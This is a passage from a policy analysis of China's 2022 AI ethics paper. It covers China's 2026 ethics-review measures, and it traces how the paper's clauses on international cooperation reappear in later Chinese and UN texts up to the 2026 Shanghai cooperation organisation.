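Article 4 of these measures also settles which organisations need an ethics committee, a point on which the Chinese and English texts of the 2022 Opinions differ. An organisation working in AI, medicine or the life sciences is required to have one only if its research touches on ethically sensitive areas.

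#### The 2026 measures

The AI-specific measures build on the 2023 measures and add criteria for AI. Digital Policy Alert's *China* (2026) dates their adoption to 20 March 2026, two weeks before their release. The measures apply to AI research and development in China that may pose ethical risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. Universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies are responsible for reviewing their own projects.

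Suppose a provincial hospital wants to develop a system that adjusts patients' drug doses without waiting for a doctor. The project leader applies to the hospital's ethics committee with a research plan, the data sources, an explanation of the algorithm, a risk assessment and an emergency plan. At least five members must attend the meeting, including specialists in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. A hospital without a suitable committee can send the project to an outside service centre. Local or national authorities may set up these centres and must supervise them.

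The committee has 30 days, or longer in complex cases, to approve the project, refuse it or ask for changes. It considers human well-being, fairness, controllability, transparency, traceability and privacy. The project leader has three working days to appeal, but only to the same committee.

This project would also need a second review by outside experts, because it is a highly autonomous decision-making system that could endanger health. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which led the drafting, explained in April 2026 that three kinds of development work need one:

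- systems that combine human and machine and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health;
- models and applications that can mobilise the public or guide opinion;
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations with risks to safety or health.

The province would appoint the experts for a provincial hospital, while companies owned by the central government and institutions directly under central bodies apply to the relevant ministry. The experts have 30 days to judge whether the first review followed the rules and reached a reasonable result. The hospital's committee then bases its final decision on their opinion. It checks the project at least every six months, compared with every twelve for other projects, and can suspend or end the work if the risks change.

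The second-review list supplies the kind of tiers that the paper left undefined. But a project can skip the second review if the rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media or generative AI already require its developer to register or seek approval through a process that includes ethics compliance. The ministry presented this exception as a way to reduce the burden on companies. Han Kun notes that recommendation and synthetic-media services able to influence opinion must already file their algorithms with the authorities, so many projects of the second kind on the list could qualify.

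#### What follows a breach

The 2026 measures contain no penalties of their own. Article 32 refers breaches to the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law, the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress and other rules. Most of the named laws are about security and data, so a developer who leaked patients' records would clearly face penalties. It is less clear what would happen to one who skipped the review without leaking any data, or whose committee approved a biased system. Organisations must provide a channel for reporting violations and register their committees, and any projects on the second-review list, on a national platform.

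The measures took effect on the day they were issued, but a month later the ministry was still working out how to apply them. In May 2026 it started a pilot programme to "explore practical approaches" to ethics review in provinces with national pilot zones for AI, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). It was too early then for a record of penalties.

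An amendment to China's Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 also commits the state to improving ethical norms for AI. The provision is a statement of policy and places no specific obligations on developers.

The Chinese review has more exact rules on deadlines, quorums and follow-up than UNESCO's assessment, and a committee can stop a project. However, it involves and informs the public much less. The measures encourage public participation in ethics education, but they give citizens no part in a review and do not require committees to publish their reasons. They also do not require committees to check projects against human rights law, although "respecting life and rights" is among their general principles.

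### How far the consistency claim holds

Zeng's claim holds for most of the technical principles. Both texts call for AI to be safe, fair, explainable and traceable, and for training and public education in AI ethics. Since 2023, Chinese regulators have turned several of these principles into questions that developers must answer before a committee.

The claim is wrong if "consistent" means that the paper contains the same commitments as UNESCO's recommendation. The paper's demands leave out the precedence of human rights, a way for individuals to obtain a correction and the sentence on mass surveillance, and the 2026 measures do not add them. The demands also omit whole subjects that have their own chapters in the recommendation, including gender, culture and labour. The paper's brevity can explain the missing subjects, but it is a weaker explanation for the three omissions on rights, which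 all concern what a person can demand from a company or the state.

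## The clauses on international cooperation, and what later became of them

Most of the paper covers how governments should treat developers and users at home, but five clauses concern relations between states. Under these clauses, each state should build an ethical system suited to its "national conditions", and all should share the benefits of AI. No state should form "exclusive groups" or maliciously obstruct other states' technology. Joint research should meet the ethics rules of every partner's country, and any international agreement should respect each country's practices.

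### Where the clauses come from

The "national conditions" clause started as a statement about China. In the 2022 Opinions, the General Office of the CCP Central Committee and the General Office of the State Council called for a system of research ethics rooted in China's stage of development and its social and cultural characteristics. In Geneva, China proposed the same approach for every government. The Opinions also called for the Chinese system to be "aligned with international trends", but the paper's clause has no similar provision.

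The rule on joint research also comes from the Opinions, almost unchanged. If a Chinese university and a Brazilian hospital develop a diagnostic system together, the project has to pass ethics review in both countries, so the team has to follow the stricter rule on each point. A laboratory could not avoid its own country's rules by moving sensitive work abroad. China left out the Opinions' second expert check, which also applied to high-risk joint projects.

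The paper's closing appeal follows the 2019 Principles, which in DigiChina's translation call for "broad consensus" on an international framework, "with full respect for each country's principles and practices". The paper calls for "international agreement" on AI ethics as well as a widely accepted framework. "International agreement" sounds firmer than "broad consensus", but in English it could mean a treaty or just a shared view.

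The nearest precedent for the clause on benefits is the 2021 military paper, which defends every country's right to technological progress and says developed countries should help developing ones to govern AI. The ethics paper calls for all countries to share the benefits but does not make anyone responsible for providing them.

### Exclusive groups, obstruction and the chip controls

On 7 October 2022, less than six weeks before China submitted the paper, the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. In the paper, the Chinese government asked states meeting in Geneva to oppose "malicious obstruction of other countries' technological development". The operative text doesn't mention chips or the United States.

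Commentators infer a link between the paper's wording and US chip restrictions mainly from later Chinese texts. Huang, in *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance*, thinks a July 2023 speech that repeats the paper's wording is about American semiconductor controls. Hine, in *China's Incoming AI Ethics Leadership Push*, connects similar language from October 2023 with US efforts to hold back China's chip industry.

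The timing makes the inference plausible, but the complaint is older than the controls. In December 2021 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs was already opposing "ideological lines", an overstretched notion of national security and "man-made barriers" in science and technology. The October controls may still explain the harsher word "malicious", which implies an intent to harm.

That word also makes the clause hard to apply. A government that restricts exports for security reasons will deny any malice, and the paper has no test for telling obstruction from legitimate control. China accepts that some control is legitimate, since it asked states in the 2021 paper to limit the proliferation risks of military AI. Doing so would probably require them to withhold technology sometimes.

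### The word "hegemony"

The operative text of the ethics paper does not contain the word "hegemony". The word appears in the 2021 military paper, which says that military AI "shall never be used as a tool to start a war or pursue hegemony". The ethics paper cites the military paper, which is probably why readers mistakenly attribute the line to the ethics paper.

Chinese diplomats have since used the word "hegemony" about AI in more than one sense. In *Remarks by Ambassador Zhang Jun at the UN Security Council Briefing*, Zhang (2023), then China's ambassador to the UN, accused "a certain developed country" of building "exclusive small clubs" and maliciously obstructing others in order to seek "technological hegemony". This combined the ethics paper's wording with an accusation that the paper does not make. Later in the speech, Zhang also opposed the use of AI to seek "military hegemony",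 which is closer to the 2021 meaning. In September 2024, Foreign Minister Wang Yi told a meeting at the UN that AI must not become a tool for maintaining hegemony.

Wang's remark appears in *Framing AI at the UN* (Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło, 2026), a policy brief from the University of Lodz in Poland that also measures how common such language is. Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło collected 794 speeches that Chinese diplomats gave at the UN in 2024 and 2025. They used text-analysis software to label passages by theme, then counted how often two themes appeared in the same passage. AI appeared with another theme 412 times, including 165 times with development, 121 times with governance and only 7 times with "hegemony & West". Adding references to the United States to that last category raised the figure to 8.

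The figure is low partly because the diplomats seldom raised hegemony on any subject. The theme accounts for 232 of the 8,451 labelled segments in the brief's table, or just under 3%. If it had come up with AI at the same rate as elsewhere, the count would have been about 12 rather than 7. That difference is too small to conclude much from, but it does not support the idea that hegemony is a central theme of China's AI diplomacy.

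However, the count probably understates the complaint. A diplomat can attack "small circles" and "decoupling" without saying "hegemony", as Zhang's successor Fu Cong did at the Security Council in December 2024. The brief quotes that speech at length as criticism of the West but does not explain which expressions qualified a passage for the hegemony label. It quotes only speeches from 2024, so it gives no example of the word from 2025.

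### How Zeng, Huang and Hine read the clauses

Zeng defends the clause on exclusive groups as a matter of fairness: "AI should not be monopolized by any rich or ideological group or club." Zeng argues that many risks are similar in different places, so countries should share what they learn through an inclusive network. The argument is strongest for countries with no large AI developers of their own. If a few rich states set the rules, other countries will have to use systems built to standards they had no part in setting. But Zeng does not discuss the part of the sentence about obstruction, where China has the most obvious stake.

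Huang, then a doctoral student at Oxford, concentrates on that stake. Huang finds the paper's language on fairness and privacy indistinguishable from what an American organisation might have written, but picks out two points, national conditions and obstruction, that would become "key to China's AI strategy". Both returned in Zhang's speech eight months later. However, "national conditions" came from the Opinions, which predate the chip controls, so officials may have copied the phrase out of habit. It could still have become useful later, and Huang's claim is mostly about that later use.

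Hine, a researcher at Bologna and Leuven, sees the paper as an argument for ethical pluralism, the view that people can interpret the same value in more than one legitimate way. Governments easily agree on "thin" values such as privacy or fairness, but disagree when they have to say what these mean in practice, for instance whether the police may search camera footage without a warrant. Hine contrasts China's position with the American policy of building coalitions around "democratic values", which rules out agreement with China on almost anything specific. Pluralism at least allows countries with different legal traditions to start talking.

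But Hine also warns that the clause could give governments "moral cover" for abusing AI, since they could tell critics to respect their cultural context. The evidence is the paper's wording on "fully respecting" different countries' practices. That wording shows how a government could use the clause, but it doesn't show that China's diplomats wrote it for that purpose.

Zeng and Huang could both be right, because a rule against exclusive groups may help poorer countries as well as China. Hine's objection is harder to reconcile with Zeng's defence, because it concerns people whose own government mistreats them, and equality between governments does not help them.

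### Can an agreement bind states and defer to them?

Whether Hine's warning comes true depends on if an agreement can bind states while deferring to their existing practices. Some deference is harmless. Treaties often set a result and let national law determine how to reach it. UNESCO's recommendation, which is not binding, lets governments consider local customs but puts human rights first. The paper's rule on joint research also respects national differences, by requiring a project to follow both countries' rules.

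The closing appeal has no such ranking and does not add the rules together. It also calls for full respect for "practices" as well as principles. If every existing practice deserves full respect, a state accused of breaking the agreement can defend itself by citing the conduct that others complain about. On a milder reading, negotiators only have to take national practices into account. Binding rules could be compatible with that reading, but China would have to say which practices are open to challenge, and it does not do so in the paper.

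Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło see the same tension in China's later speeches. They call the resulting model multilateral in form but "strongly state-centric in substance", and doubt that it can produce enforceable rules. They also describe the vagueness as deliberate, but a count of themes cannot establish that.

*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) is more hopeful. This memo from MIRI, an American research institute that warns of human extinction from AI, lists Chinese statements as evidence that China wants to coordinate. Its strongest evidence is Xi Jinping's agreement with President Biden in November 2024 that AI should not control nuclear weapons. The agreement sets a definite limit with no exception for national practice, but it is very narrow and did not require either leader to change how the state treats its citizens. The memo quotes China's 2023 initiative as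 supporting an international institution but omits the initiative's call for "full respect for differences in policies and practices".

### From the Security Council to the 2025 Action Plan

China returned to these clauses in several later texts. After Zhang's remarks in July 2023, Xi announced the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) that October, two weeks before Britain's AI Safety Summit. China then introduced the UN General Assembly resolution *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024). A year later, a government-hosted conference in Shanghai published the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025).

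| The paper, 2022 | Zhang's remarks, 2023 | Initiative, 2023 | Resolution, 2024 | Action Plan, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National conditions | Present | "National sovereignty" instead | "National circumstances and priorities" | Present, alongside sovereignty |
| Shared benefits | Present | Equal rights to develop and use AI | The main subject | Present |
| No exclusive groups or obstruction | Present, with an accusation | Present, with supply chains added | Absent | Only "technology barriers" |
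| Joint research under each partner's ethics rules | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Agreement that respects national practices | Guiding principles by consensus | Present | Absent | UN-based system that respects "developmental differences" |

Sovereignty was the main addition in the Initiative, which said that states supplying AI to another country should obey its laws, and that nobody should use AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in another country's internal affairs. This goes further than "national conditions", which only lets a government design its own rules, because sovereignty also gives the government a claim against foreign companies and governments. The Initiative also called for open-source AI, opposed "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt supply chains, and supported discussions within the UN on an international institution to govern AI. The 2022 paper had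 named no forum.

The General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 1 July 2024. It had 143 co-sponsors, according to *中国代表团在禁化武组织第107届执理会第10项议题"新兴技术"下的发言* (2024), a statement by China's delegation to the chemical weapons watchdog, the OPCW. The resolution won that support by omitting most of the contentious wording, including any mention of exclusive groups, obstruction or sovereignty. It calls for a "non-discriminatory business environment" and notes with concern that actions contrary to international law could hinder AI development. China could read its complaint about export controls into either passage without other states having to accept that reading.

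The resolution also repeatedly calls for respect for human rights. Where it asks states to act in line with national circumstances, it adds "in full respect, promotion and protection of human rights". China accepted this condition in New York, though it had not attached it to "national conditions" in its Geneva paper. However, the resolution is not binding and excludes military AI. It supports a "central and coordinating role" for the UN in development cooperation, not in AI governance as a whole.

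By the time of the Action Plan, China was calling the UN the "main channel" and backing two new UN bodies, a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue among governments. The Action Plan again left out the complaint about exclusive groups. China had included that complaint in texts it issued alone, but not in the two issued in the name of a wider body, the General Assembly and the Shanghai conference. Most likely, other governments would not endorse it, or China preferred not to ask them.

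None of these texts includes the rule on joint research. The Action Plan suggests something close to the opposite, "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment", through which one country could accept an assessment done in another. This would save developers time, but partners would have to trust each other's reviewers.

China did the most practical work on shared benefits, though on a small scale. In September 2024 it issued a capacity-building plan with ten promised actions, and in June 2025 it held a training course with the OPCW in Shanghai. The course had 39 participants from 28 countries, according to *中国代表团在禁化武组织第110届执理会议题9"新兴技术"下所作发言*, a statement by China's delegation to the OPCW.

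### The new organisation and the 2026 plans

All 193 UN members met in Geneva in the summer of 2026 for the first session of the global dialogue, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). China launched its own organisation at almost the same time. On 16 July, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. They included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, 10 African countries and 12 Asian countries, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

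Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that the organisation operates outside the UN system. This is in tension with China's insistence on the UN as the main channel, and a critic could call a body of 29 states an exclusive group. China can reply that it has invited other countries to join and that the founding agreement, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), follows the purposes of the UN Charter. UN Secretary-General António Guterres also attended the launch and called the organisation a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative, Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported. The ministry's summary of the agreement describes general aims but mentions no binding ethical rules for members.

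Chinese ministries released two plans at the conference the next day. One, from the National Development and Reform Commission and other departments, covers data, computing power, open-source communities and training, according to China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). The other, an action plan on international AI ethics governance guided by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, is closer to the 2022 paper. According to Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026), it again calls on countries to act in light of their "national conditions" and to use agile governance and tiered risk control. The ministry also promises to help developing countries build the capacity to govern AI.

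China repeated the older complaint in its own statements. Xinhua reported in September 2026 that Fu had told the Security Council that every country may choose its AI products freely, and criticised "small circles" that force states to take sides. This treats the issue as a customer's freedom to buy, which also suits Chinese companies that want to sell abroad. In November Fu again warned against "erecting technological barriers", according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). Fu does not use the word "hegemony" in either report.

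### Hine's forecast

Hine gave a 70% chance that China would release "a highly influential global AI ethics framework targeted at developing countries" within two years. As part of the same forecast, Hine expected China to tie the framework to the Digital Silk Road, its loose programme of digital projects abroad. The essay is undated, but Hine wrote it after the November 2023 safety summit and apparently before the July 2024 resolution, which it does not mention. The two years would therefore have ended before July 2026.

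Nothing China issued in that time fits this forecast. The 2024 resolution and capacity-building plan were for developing countries, but dealt more with access and skills than with ethics. The 2025 Action Plan covers ethics only in passing and does not mention the Digital Silk Road. In the conclusion, Hine describes the forecast more loosely as "an AI governance framework aimed at developing countries". The 2024 and 2025 plans are closer to that, but still lack the link with the Digital Silk Road.

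The July 2026 ethics plan is the best match. It is a new document written for other countries, as Hine expected, and its follow-up work focuses on the developing world. But it came too late, Xinhua's summary places it under the UN's Global Digital Compact and doesn't mention the Digital Silk Road, and five months is too short to call it highly influential. The forecast failed on its stated terms, though Hine was right about the direction of Chinese policy. One miss at 70% is weak evidence about the quality of the reasoning, since well-judged forecasts at that level should fail three times in ten.
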